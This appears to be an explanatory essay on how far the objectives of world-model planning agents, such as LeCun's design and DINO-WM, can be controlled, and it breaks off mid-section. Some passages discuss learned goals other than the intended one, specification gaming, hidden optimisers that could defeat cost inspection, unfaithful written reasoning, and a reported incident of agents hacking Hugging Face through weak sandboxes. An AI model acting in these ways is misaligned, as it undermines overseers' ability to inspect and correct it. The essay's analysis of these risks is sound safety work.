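# Controllable objectives for agents that plan with a world model

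## How does an agent plan with its own world model?

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. A planning agent predicts what each of many possible courses of action would lead to, scores the predictions, and carries out the course with the best score. Many other agents instead use a policy, a trained function that maps observations straight to an action. Control engineers were already using planning to steer industrial processes in the 1970s. The predictions can now come from a neural network that has learned from recordings how the world responds to actions.

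Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former head of AI research at Meta, thinks advanced AI should plan with a world model, partly because the agent's objective is then a separate component that people can write and inspect. Critics reply that nobody knows how to write an objective that stays safe when a powerful search optimizes for it. The basic version of this design fits in a few lines.

### The planning problem

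An agent that plans with a world model has four parts. The *encoder* turns an observation, usually a camera image, into a latent state, which is a compressed numerical description of the situation. The *world model* predicts the next latent state from a latent state and an action. The *objective*, or cost, assigns a number to a predicted state, and lower is better. The *planner* searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost.

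In symbols, the agent starts from what it observes now and rolls the world model forward:

s_0 = encoder(observation)

s_(t+1) = world model(s_t, a_t)

The planner then chooses the actions a_0, a_1, …, a_H that minimise the summed cost of the predicted states:

J = C(s_1) + C(s_2) + … + C(s_(H+1))

The planning horizon is the number of steps the plan covers. Only s_0 comes from a sensor. The model predicts every state in the sum, and each prediction is the input to the next one.

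Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a room. Route A takes 10 seconds and passes close to a vase. Route B takes 14 seconds and avoids it. If the only cost is 1 for each predicted second before the cup arrives, then J is 10 for route A and 14 for route B, so the planner chooses A. It does so even if the world model accurately predicts that the robot's elbow will pass a centimetre from the vase, because no term in J depends on the vase.

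*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually simple recipe for training a world model. The data are recordings of camera frames and the actions between them, without scores or task labels. An encoder compresses each frame of 224 by 224 pixels into 192 numbers. The world model takes those numbers and the action, and predicts the 192 numbers of the next frame. Training reduces the squared distance between this prediction and the encoding of the actual next frame. With this rule alone, the encoder could map every image to the same numbers, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. A second training term prevents this collapse by pushing the encodings to spread out in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud.

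LeCun calls a model that predicts encodings instead of pixels a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Such a model can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025, *V-JEPA 2*).

The task enters only when the agent plans. In the systems that Maes, Assran and their colleagues built, it enters as a picture. A person supplies an image of the desired outcome, the encoder turns it into a goal state s_goal, and the cost is the distance between the last predicted state and that goal. Maes and colleagues use the squared distance:

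C = ‖s_last − s_goal‖²

For the robot, the picture might be a photograph of the cup standing on the far table. This cost is the sum above with every term but the last set to zero. Events along the way affect it only if they change the final state.

### The cross-entropy method

The planner cannot try every sequence, since the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the horizon. The usual shortcut is the cross-entropy method, which alternates between guessing at random and narrowing the guesses. Maes and colleagues use these settings for Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position:

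1. Start with a normal distribution over action sequences, with mean zero and variance one.
2. Draw 300 action sequences from the distribution.
3. Run each sequence through the world model and compute its cost.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
5. Replace the mean and variance of the distribution with the mean and variance of those 30.
6. Go back to step 2, for 30 rounds in all. The mean of the last distribution is the plan.

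That comes to 9,000 candidate plans. Each covers five steps of the world model, so the search makes 45,000 predictions before the agent moves. This takes less than a second. For the other tasks, Maes and colleagues stop the search after 10 rounds.

In the robot's case, most of the first 300 sequences would be aimless, but a few would happen to drift towards the far table. The method keeps those few and samples the next 300 to resemble them. After some rounds, nearly all the samples are small variations on a single route. If sequences are scored only on time, those along route A tend to displace those along route B from the best 30. But the method isn't guaranteed to find the best plan overall, and a run of lucky early samples along B could make the search settle there. It also works less well as the number of action dimensions grows.

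### Model predictive control

An agent that carried out a long plan without observing the results would drift away from its predictions, because small errors accumulate from one predicted step to the next. The standard remedy is model predictive control, in which the agent plans, carries out only the first few actions, observes its new state, and plans again from there.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested the same world model with and without replanning. Replanning raised the success rate from 74% to 96% in a task where the agent has to move from one room to another through a door, from 80% to 98% in a maze, and from 86% to 90% on Push-T.

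How often to replan is a design choice. Assran and colleagues' robot arms replan after every action. Maes and colleagues' agent finishes its five-step plan before replanning. Each step is a block of five actions, so the agent takes 25 actions between observations. A Push-T trial allows 50 actions, so the agent plans at most twice.

Replanning corrects the agent's estimate of where it is but doesn't change its objective. If the robot slips on its way past the vase, the next observation shows the slip and the next plan allows for it. But if the objective penalizes only time, the new plan will still pass close to the vase whenever that is quicker.

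### LeCun's design of 2022

LeCun set out a much fuller agent in June 2022, in a position paper called *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides that borrow the paper's title, quotes its ambition: machines whose behaviour is "driven by intrinsic objectives" and does not depend on external rewards or supervision. The design has these modules:

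- *Perception* does the encoder's job and estimates the present state of the world from the sensors.
- The *world model* predicts future states. It also fills in parts of the present state that the sensors miss, such as whatever stands behind the sofa.
- The *intrinsic cost* is the hard-wired part of the objective, which no training can alter. LeCun's comparison is with pain, hunger and other basic drives in animals.
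- The *critic* is the trained part of the objective. It estimates how much intrinsic cost will follow later from a given state.
- The *actor* proposes action sequences and improves them until their predicted cost is low, so the planner belongs here. It also contains a policy.
- *Short-term memory* stores past, present and predicted states along with their costs.
- The *configurator* adjusts all the other modules to the task at hand.

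The critic is important when the planner cannot predict a whole route. Suppose the robot can predict only five seconds ahead. Neither route is finished by then, both have cost 5, and the planner has no reason to prefer either. A good critic would estimate the remaining cost at 5 seconds for route A and 9 for route B. Adding these estimates to the costs so far gives the original totals of 10 and 14. The critic learns to make such estimates from memory, by pairing past states with the intrinsic cost that followed. So a planner with a short horizon relies on a learned estimate of any cost beyond that horizon, even if people wrote the intrinsic cost by hand.

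The configurator also has a large influence on the plan. In LeCun's scheme, the intrinsic cost and the critic are each a weighted sum of several terms, and the configurator sets the weights so that the agent can pursue different sub-goals at different times. The hard-wired terms stay fixed, but their influence on a plan can vary from task to task. The configurator is the least developed of the seven modules, and LeCun leaves open how it would learn to split a complicated task into sub-goals.

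The agent can run in two modes, which LeCun likens to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. In the slow mode (Mode-2 in the paper), the agent proposes actions, predicts their results, adds up the cost, improves the proposal, acts, and starts over, as the sections above describe. In the fast mode (Mode-1), perception passes the present state to the policy, which returns an action. The world model makes no predictions, and the planner does not run.

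LeCun wants both modes because planning takes a lot of computation. His agent has only one world model, which the configurator sets up for one task at a time, so it can't plan two tasks at once. But it can train its policy to reproduce the actions the planner found, and then do the same task by reflex. After enough trips, the robot would walk past the vase without searching for a plan. In the fast mode, the objective influences actions only through the plans the policy learned to copy, because the agent doesn't evaluate each action against the objective before taking it.

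*A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), a page of online notes on the paper, adds that every module is differentiable. An agent can therefore plan by gradient descent, calculating how a small change in an action would change the cost and adjusting the plan to lower it, instead of sampling at random. Results so far mostly favour random sampling, although gradient descent sounds more efficient. Zhou and colleagues reached 28% on Push-T with gradient descent and 86% with the cross-entropy method, which uses random sampling, both without replanning. Maes and colleagues reached 84% with the best of three gradient methods and 96% with the cross-entropy method.

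### The systems that exist

Three published systems, all with LeCun among their authors, plan in the way described here. The table gives their main results.

| System | Test | Planning horizon | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM (2024) | Simulation, 50 trials per task | 5 steps (25 actions) | Maze 98%; two rooms with a door 96%; two-joint arm 92%; Push-T 90% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) | Real robot arms in two laboratories, 10 trials per task in each | 1 step | Reaching 100%; grasping a cup 65%, a box 25%; moving while holding a cup or a box 75%; picking up and placing a cup 80%, a box 65% |
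| LeWorldModel (2026) | Simulation, 50 trials for each of three training runs | 5 steps (25 actions) | Push-T 96% |

The systems differ mostly in where the encoder comes from. DINO-WM, by Zhou and colleagues, uses DINOv2, an image model that Meta had already trained on ordinary pictures, and trains only the world model. Its predictions were good, but planning was slow. A search with 100 samples and 10 rounds took 53 seconds. Maes and colleagues train a small encoder and the world model together, and their system plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It outperforms DINO-WM on Push-T, where DINO-WM scored 92% in their own rerun. It does slightly worse than DINO-WM at moving a cube with a simulated arm, and it also falls behind on the two-room task, the simplest of the tasks.

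V-JEPA 2-AC is the only one of these systems that has handled real objects. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a world model on under 62 hours of robot recordings, including failures. The two laboratories where they tested the robot arms do not appear in those recordings. They compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, after training Octo further on the same collection of recordings. Octo picked up and placed the cup in 15% of trials, compared with 80% for V-JEPA 2-AC, and the box in 10%. With ten trials per laboratory, these percentages are imprecise, but the gap on the cup task is hard to attribute to chance.

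Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place trial. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action, with 800 samples and 10 rounds. That is still slow, since a pick-and-place run of 18 actions takes almost five minutes of planning.

People did part of the planning, too. For pick-and-place, Assran and colleagues gave the arm three pictures in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The arm pursued the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. It planned only one step ahead, and each step moved it at most about 13 centimetres, so it only had to get closer to the current picture. Assran and colleagues say that working without the intermediate pictures would require long-horizon planning, which is still difficult because errors accumulate and the number of possible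 sequences grows. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from video at four frames per second, and at that rate, comparing the robot's two routes across the room would take 56 prediction steps for route B alone.

To plan further ahead, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of models. A higher-level model would predict coarse states over long periods, and each state would become a goal for a more detailed model below it. Maes and colleagues also name hierarchical models as the next step for planning beyond short horizons.

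How well these agents plan depends heavily on the data their world models were trained on. DINO-WM's success rate on Push-T rose from 8% with 200 recordings to 92% with 18,500. When Zhou and colleagues moved the wall and the door to new positions, a version trained on varied layouts still succeeded in 82% of trials. The success rate was 34% with block shapes that were absent from the training data. Errors in a world model can also mislead the planner, since the search may favour precisely those plans whose results the model overestimates.

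All three systems implement only part of the design LeCun proposed in 2022. They have perception, a world model, a planner and a cost that measures distance to a goal image, but they lack a hard-wired intrinsic cost, a critic and a configurator, and they do not switch between a fast mode and a slow one. Their success rates are evidence that search through a learned world model can work on short tasks, but none of the three yet tests an agent that runs on the full objective LeCun describes.

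LeCun left Meta after twelve years and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), based in Paris, to develop the approach. IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* reported in March 2026 that the company had raised $1.03 billion in seed funding, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, while it employed about a dozen researchers. It is aiming at uses where reliability, controllability and safety matter most, including industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. Michael Rabbat, one of the lead researchers on V-JEPA 2, runs its work on world models. The company's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that the project "starts with fundamental research" and contrasted it with start-ups that can release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

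## Why does the way a machine is built decide how it can be controlled?

Suppose the robot's owner wants it to stay farther from the vase. What she has to change depends on what form the robot's goal takes. The goal may be implicit in the weights of a trained policy, a sentence given to a language model, or a cost that a planner computes for every candidate plan.

### Where the goal is

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, a reward function scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights (the numbers inside its neural network) to make high-scoring actions more likely. The trained network, called a policy, doesn't contain the reward function, only the habits that the rewards produced. To make a robot trained this way avoid a vase, its owner has to change the reward and train the policy again. Before the robot moves, she can inspect its next action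 and the activity inside its network, but there is no plan for her to read.

The policy may also have learned a different goal from the intended one. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes agents that Langosco and colleagues rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. The agents learned to head for the upper right corner, where the cheese was during training. As long as the cheese stayed there, going to the corner earned the same reward as going to the cheese, so the mistake did not show in the training scores. Moving the cheese in some of the training mazes did not eliminate the problem.

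A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model (LLM) and turns its answers into actions. The owner can type "keep away from the vase", and the agent's behaviour may change at once, but the model's training determines how it responds to that instruction. To change how the model generally behaves, she needs to fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples or ratings of the behaviour she wants. Before the agent acts, she can read the instructions and usually a written plan, though the plan may leave out what produced the action.

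With a planner, she adds a term to the cost function. Before the robot moves, she can inspect the predicted states and see how much each term contributes to the total. She can still miss a wrong prediction or something that no term covers, as with the vase.

| | Policy trained by reward | Language-model agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the goal is | Implicit in the weights | In written instructions and in trained dispositions | In a cost computed for each plan |
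| What people must alter | The reward, followed by retraining | The instructions, or the weights for lasting dispositions | The cost |
| What people can inspect before an action | The next action and the network's activity | The instructions and any written reasoning or plan | The predicted states and the cost of each |
| What can go wrong unseen | The policy learned another goal that earned the same reward | The written plan omits what produced the action | A prediction is wrong, or the cost omits something |

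In practice the designs overlap, since developers also use rewards to train language models. In *World Models*, slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) recognises only two ways to build an agent. The first, in which he includes language-model agents, maps a state directly to an action. The second searches for actions whose predicted consequences accomplish the task.

### LeCun's case for control by design

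LeCun wants AI systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The phrase appears in the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, and he used it again in Paris in February 2025, adding that LLMs rely on fine-tuning, according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

In the Harvard version, the objective has a task cost, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, and guardrails, which are fixed terms for safety. The planner minimises their sum over the whole predicted route:

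J = task cost + w × [G(s_1) + G(s_2) + …]

G is the guardrail cost of a predicted state and w is its weight. Suppose G is 1 for each predicted second the robot spends within 20 centimetres of the vase, and route A includes one such second. Route A's total cost is now 10 + w, and route B's is still 14. With a weight of 5, route A's total is 15, so the planner chooses B without any retraining.

When the agent plans, it chooses actions only by minimising the objective J, so changing J changes what it does. The world model predicts how things move and has no goals built into it, so it works equally well with different objectives. J scores every candidate plan, so a guardrail in J also applies to tasks that nobody had in mind when they wrote it. LeCun applies guardrails to each predicted state and at each level of a hierarchy of models. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the high-level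 plan produces a sub-goal, getting to the airport, and the search for a way to get there has its own guardrails.

LeCun's 2022 paper gives further reasons for putting the goal in an objective. A behaviour programmed for a specific situation can become useless in unexpected conditions, whereas an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it. Planning also reduces the need for real experiments. A policy that learns without a world model has to try actions in the world to find out their cost, which LeCun calls slow and potentially dangerous. Dawid and LeCun's *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) also explains that an agent can estimate a future cost without acting because its cost function is known.

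The safety terms would belong to the intrinsic cost, which training cannot alter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists breaches of hard-coded behavioural constraints under this cost, along with damage to the agent. LeCun thinks the intrinsic cost has to stay fixed because otherwise the agent's behaviour could drift.

Existing systems support the claim that people can change the task without retraining. V-JEPA 2-AC reached for, grasped and carried objects with the same weights; only the goal pictures changed. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) shows that the cost formula can change too. It keeps LeWorldModel frozen and adds a second term to the cost, with a weight of 10. A decoder, another trained network, translates the predicted final state into a description, and the new term penalises any mismatch with the description of the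 goal. On Push-T, the original cost was low for some actions whose decoded outcome did not match the goal. The new term raised the cost of those actions and redirected the search. Both examples concern the task, so they don't show whether guardrails keep an agent safe.

LeCun combines this case with a much harsher claim about language models. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

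P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token a language model generates has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. Yann LeCun concluded in 2024 that models that generate text one token at a time "are not controllable" and that only a major redesign could fix this.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. LeCun grants in his April 2026 slides that AI can write code and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would be nearly impossible if errors accumulated that way. The argument also applies to his alternative, because a world model's errors accumulate too. The agent copes by replanning from new observations, and a language-model agent that reads the result of each action can correct itself in much the same way.

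LeCun's argument about fine-tuning is more persuasive. Fine-tuning makes unwanted answers less likely, but a prompt unlike the training examples can still bring them out. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain an LLM completely, and that objective-driven systems could evaluate safety constraints before they act, according to the Chinese report *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (金融界, 2026). He admitted that building such systems would not be simple. According to a Korean report of his remarks that day, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. The two statements are compatible if fine-tuning lowers the risk without eliminating it. Control by design is meant to do more than lower the risk, but that depends on the objective really being separate from everything the machine has learned.

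### Learned parts inside the objective

People write the cost formula, but it scores latent states rather than the world itself, and training determines the numbers in those states. LeWorldModel describes a scene in 192 numbers, none of which is labelled "distance to the vase". A guardrail for the vase would need another learned part to extract that distance, just as the extra term in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* needs its decoder.

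The critic makes it harder to swap the objective. Suppose again that the robot can predict only five seconds ahead, and that route A reaches the vase in the seventh second. The owner adds her penalty of 5. Over the first five seconds both routes still cost 5, because the vase is beyond the horizon. The critic learned under the old objective, so it still estimates a further cost of 5 for route A and 9 for route B. The totals are still 10 and 14, so the robot sets off along route A. Two seconds later a new plan takes the vase into account, but by then a detour may cost more than the penalty.

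The penalty affects the agent's initial choice of route only after somebody retrains the critic. Retraining may not require new experience, since the new cost could be used to rescore past states in the agent's memory. But LeCun's claim that the objective can change without retraining holds only for events that the planner itself predicts.

People would also have less direct control over what the critic learns. In Dawid and LeCun's account, changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. Social norms would then be learned in the trained part of the objective, so nobody could read or edit them as they could a hand-written term.

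The effect of even a fixed guardrail depends on its weight. With a weight of 3 instead of 5, route A has a cost of 13 and the robot goes past the vase. Since the configurator sets the weights, an immutable safety term could stay in the code but have almost no effect on the plan.

### When a plan becomes a habit

Distillation, in which the fast-mode policy learns to copy the planner's actions, creates a much larger gap. Suppose the robot has learned route A in this way. However large a vase penalty its owner then adds, the robot will still walk past the vase in fast mode. A guardrail on plans has no effect either, because the fast mode makes no plans. To change what the robot does in fast mode, she has to run the planner under the new objective and train the policy on the results. Until then, the goal is implicit in the policy's weights, as it is in a robot trained by reward. The policy has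 also learned only from situations where the planner supplied examples, so elsewhere it may do things the planner would not choose.

LeCun also suggests using the distilled policy to supply a first guess, which the planner then improves. The cost function still scores the final plan, so a new guardrail takes effect immediately, although if the policy was trained before the guardrail was added, the search may settle on a plan close to the policy's guess. This would preserve much of the control he wants, but the planner would have to run every time.

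Slow planning gives developers a reason to distil the planner into a faster controller. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds of planning per action, which is too long for most robots. *LePlanner* (2026) proposes an "amortized" controller for world models, meaning that training takes over part of the work that a search would otherwise repeat for each decision. How much control the design offers depends on how often the machine plans. A company could truthfully describe its product as objective-driven because a planner trained it, even if the planner rarely runs once customers have it.

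### Whether the modules stay separate

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that LeCun's agent would be easier to interpret than most because its planning is explicit. People could check a plan for catastrophic states before the agent carries it out. The post also expresses doubt that the modules would stay cleanly separated, especially if developers train them together. The world model or the configurator might then learn a policy of its own.

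If training adjusts the robot's world model to lower the robot's cost as well as to predict accurately, the model might come to predict disaster on every route except A. The planner would then choose A under almost any objective, so the model's predictions, rather than the objective, would determine the route. An engineer who inspected the cost would find nothing wrong with it.

LeCun's paper doesn't say that developers should train all the modules together, and the post's author conceded this to a commenter. But the paper does allow gradients of the cost to pass back through the world model for learning as well as for planning. The post's author also thinks that a configurator could hardly learn to adjust the other modules without some joint training. In the three systems that exist, developers trained the world model only to predict and added the cost afterwards, so the modules are separate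 in the sense LeCun needs. But these systems have no configurator, so we can learn little from them about the part of the design where joint training seems most likely.

A related worry is that training could produce a hidden optimiser, a learned part that searches for ways to reach a goal nobody gave it. *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a discussion of the paper on the same forum, asks whether this could happen in the critic, the world model or the actor. A commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* argued that training tends to produce internal search where search improves the results, and that LeCun's agent already has a planner, so there is less pressure to develop a second one. Another commenter objected that each module has its own job, which internal search might help it do.

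The reply seems strongest for a world model that learns only from its prediction errors on fixed recordings. Training does not reward it for steering the world, because its predictions cannot change the recordings. The reply is weaker for a configurator, which would presumably learn from how well whole tasks turn out. These arguments are untested, since nobody has built the full agent.

The commenters also disagreed about how well people could interpret such an agent. A sceptic called it a pile of numbers from training, like any other neural network, with a cost function added. A defender of the design replied that there would be a clear reason for an action, namely that the agent predicted it would lead to a particular low-cost state, but granted that the state itself might be hard to decode. The robot's owner could see at once that it had chosen between routes A and B based on the time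 cost. To learn what route A would do to the vase, she would need a reliable translation of the latent states. This limits what she could learn, but a policy trained by reward would not even show her how the routes compared.

### Goals in plain words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language-model agents are the safer design, because people can give them goals in ordinary words. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant begins with a written backstory. The program records what the inhabitant observes as sentences, and a language model picks out the important memories and writes a plan for the day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking his neighbours for their votes. Anyone who opened his files could have read that goal.

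Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument challenges the use of mathematical objectives. Popov and colleagues wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the brick over. A person could simply tell a language-model agent to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones, and the model's common sense would rule out flipping. Instructions in words can also settle questions that training leaves open. An agent rewarded for finding yellow diagonal lines may later have to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. A person could tell a language-model agent which one to choose. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, the brick was flipped because the objective was mathematical, and LeCun's planner has the same kind of objective.

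They also estimate what this would do to the risk of catastrophe. They start from a calculation by Joe Carlsmith, which puts the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at about 10% if people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI):

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The four factors are the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that this permanently disempowers humanity, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third factors by ten and halve the second, which gives about 0.05%. Halving the first and third and cutting the second by a quarter gives 1.9%. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on the size of the cuts, which are judgements rather than measurements. In a later reply to a critic named Yum, Kirk-Giannini stressed that the argument concerns loss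 of control, not deliberate misuse.

The weak point of a language-model agent is the link between its written goal and its actions. A planner's program computes the cost of every candidate and picks the one with the lowest. A language-model agent's program gives the model a sentence, and the model's training determines how it responds. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether an advanced model might develop its own goals and write them into its plans. They reply that nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, that its weights don't change while the agent runs, and that people could read any scheme it stored in the agent's memory. An older model such as GPT-4 could also grade each plan for danger.

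Some evidence suggests that a model's readable reasoning doesn't always show what led to its answer. Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer because of a bias in the prompt, without mentioning that bias. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar prompts on GPT-4 and did not get the same errors. Their result is reassuring about GPT-4, but it doesn't establish that a more capable model's written plan will contain everything that influenced it.

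Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that the model is unaware of its role, which is less plausible now that developers train models to work as agents. LeCun complains that such systems need enormous numbers of examples or massive simulation, and a model trained that way has plenty of information about what its answers do. A commenter on the version they posted on the Alignment Forum also raised security, recalling that the researcher Paul Christiano had worried about attacks on the base model in a similar scheme and had proposed protections that required a lot of resources. The commenter found no comparable discussion for language-model agents.

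In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called recent incidents of this kind "totally preventable".

LeCun's reading of the incident gives little support to his own design. If the agents only did what people asked, a planner given the same request and sandbox could have caused the same trouble, because a planner is built to do what its objective specifies. The incident would support his design more if the agents had pursued an aim that nobody gave them. Such an aim would probably have come from their training, and people could not have found it by reading the agents' instructions.

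## Can what people want be written as a cost on predicted states?

The owner of the cup-carrying robot has to turn what she wants into a number that a program can compute from predicted states. This would be hard even if the world model predicted everything correctly.

### What a goal picture leaves out

In the three existing systems, the cost is the distance from the predicted state to a goal picture, such as a photograph of the cup on the far table. The user doesn't need to define "cup" or "table", and can set any task whose result they can photograph.

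A goal photograph shows one moment from one angle. If the vase stands outside the frame, a plan that smashes it and a plan that spares it can have the same cost. The same goes for anything else the camera can't see at the end, such as whether the coffee is still warm or the noise woke the baby. And no single picture can express a condition, such as "stay where you are if somebody is asleep on the sofa."

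The photograph also shows things she doesn't care about. Suppose there was a newspaper on the table when she took the photograph, and someone has since moved the newspaper 3 units to the left. For simplicity, let the encoding be two numbers, the positions of the cup and the newspaper. If the robot puts the cup exactly in place and ignores the newspaper, the cost is 0² + 3² = 9. If it leaves the cup 2 units short, at the edge of the table, and uses the remaining time to put the newspaper back, the cost is 2² + 0² = 4, so the planner chooses this second plan.

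A real encoding has many more numbers, and training determines how strongly each feature of the scene affects the distance. Nobody decides that the cup matters more than the newspaper. The resulting distance can mislead a search even on simple tasks. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* showed that some failed Push-T plans had low costs.

The owner can add cost terms for the vase, the noise and the coffee. The result then depends on how the planner treats the things she forgot to include.

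### What happens to the things nobody lists

Suppose that speed s and care c share a budget of 10, so that s + c = 10, and that the true value of the robot's work is s × c. An even split is best and gives 25. The table shows some other splits, along with two scores that the owner might use as her objective. (Higher is better for all of them. A planner would minimise the same scores with the sign reversed.)

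| Speed s | Care c | True value s × c | Score if only speed counts | Score 2s + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 18 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

If the objective counts only speed, the work of a robot that starts out slow and careful becomes more valuable at first, rising from 16 to 25. After the robot reaches an even split between speed and care, every further gain in the score makes its work less valuable, and at the maximum score the work is worth nothing. An owner who saw only the early improvement would conclude that her objective was fine.

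In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them, but limited resources restrict which combinations are possible. A robot has a proxy objective that rewards only some of these attributes, and it keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

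If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of those attributes a little more, use the freed resources for something the proxy rewards, and get a better score, so it would not have settled.

A neglected attribute's lowest possible value might be harmless, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall very far. If that attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low, whichever incomplete proxy she chose and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

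Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. An even split gives 5 for each, or 20 in total. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being, the system scores best with about 7.1 for each of those and 0 for the other two, which lowers the true value to about 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the optimisation step by step, the true value rose, levelled off and then fell, ending in a loss for every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

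The robot with the cup doesn't meet all the theorem's assumptions. The theorem concerns optimisation to the limit, and a planner that compares 9,000 short plans stops well before that. The theorem also assumes that giving up some of the neglected thing improves the score. Passing closer to the vase can save time, so an objective that measures only time puts the vase at risk. Changing the colour of the curtains wouldn't improve the score, so the robot has no reason to do it. Omissions are therefore most dangerous where the omitted thing competes with the task for time, space, energy or money. A more capable agent could find uses for more things, so more omissions would matter.

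The rise and fall also appeared when Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimised language models against a learned stand-in for human judgement. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts that the stand-in's score kept rising while true performance peaked and then got worse. A fixed model, not human raters, scored the "true" performance, so the experiment did not measure human judgement directly.

Searching harder for high-scoring plans stays useful if extreme scores mostly come from plans that really are extremely good. If they mostly come from extreme errors in the proxy, a harder search first becomes useless and then harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports this pattern across a range of statistical distributions. A proxy's average error is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the proxy will be under search.

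### Listing everything with the wrong weights

Completing the list may not be enough, as the last column of the table shows. The score 2s + c rewards care as well as speed, but its maximum is still at s = 10 and c = 0, where the true value is 0. Changing the weight on speed doesn't fix this. With any weight above 1, the robot spends the whole budget on speed, and with any weight below 1, it spends the whole budget on care. At exactly 1, every split has the same score. To get the even split, the owner would need terms with diminishing returns, such as log s + log c, so she has to get the shape of each term right as well as its weight. The same applies to LeCun's intrinsic cost and critic, because both are weighted sums.

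*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases in general, partly in response to the philosopher Sven Neth, who had objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies with something missing. It considers the states in which no attribute can increase without a decrease in another. If people would hate even one of those states, there is a proxy that rewards every attribute they care about and still drives the world to that state. For example, an agent running a restaurant might care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off between the two, it could buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

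Cross and colleagues also consider an objective that is right almost everywhere. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains collide. The agent's objective agrees on the three safe settings but gives the collision a value of 1, so an agent that optimises it strongly picks the collision. They prove that, in a continuous world, such disastrous objectives exist however closely the objective has to match human values, as long as it may differ from them in some small region.

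That result shows that bad objectives exist, but Cross and colleagues say it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. The objective in their proof has a thin spike at the worst possible state, which they call not particularly natural. Their work gives a good reason not to trust an objective merely because it passed many tests, but the robot's owner can't use it to judge how worried to be about hers.

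### Correcting the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two solutions. In one, the robot keeps constant every attribute that the proxy omits, so any gain in the score is a real gain. But the robot would have to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed.

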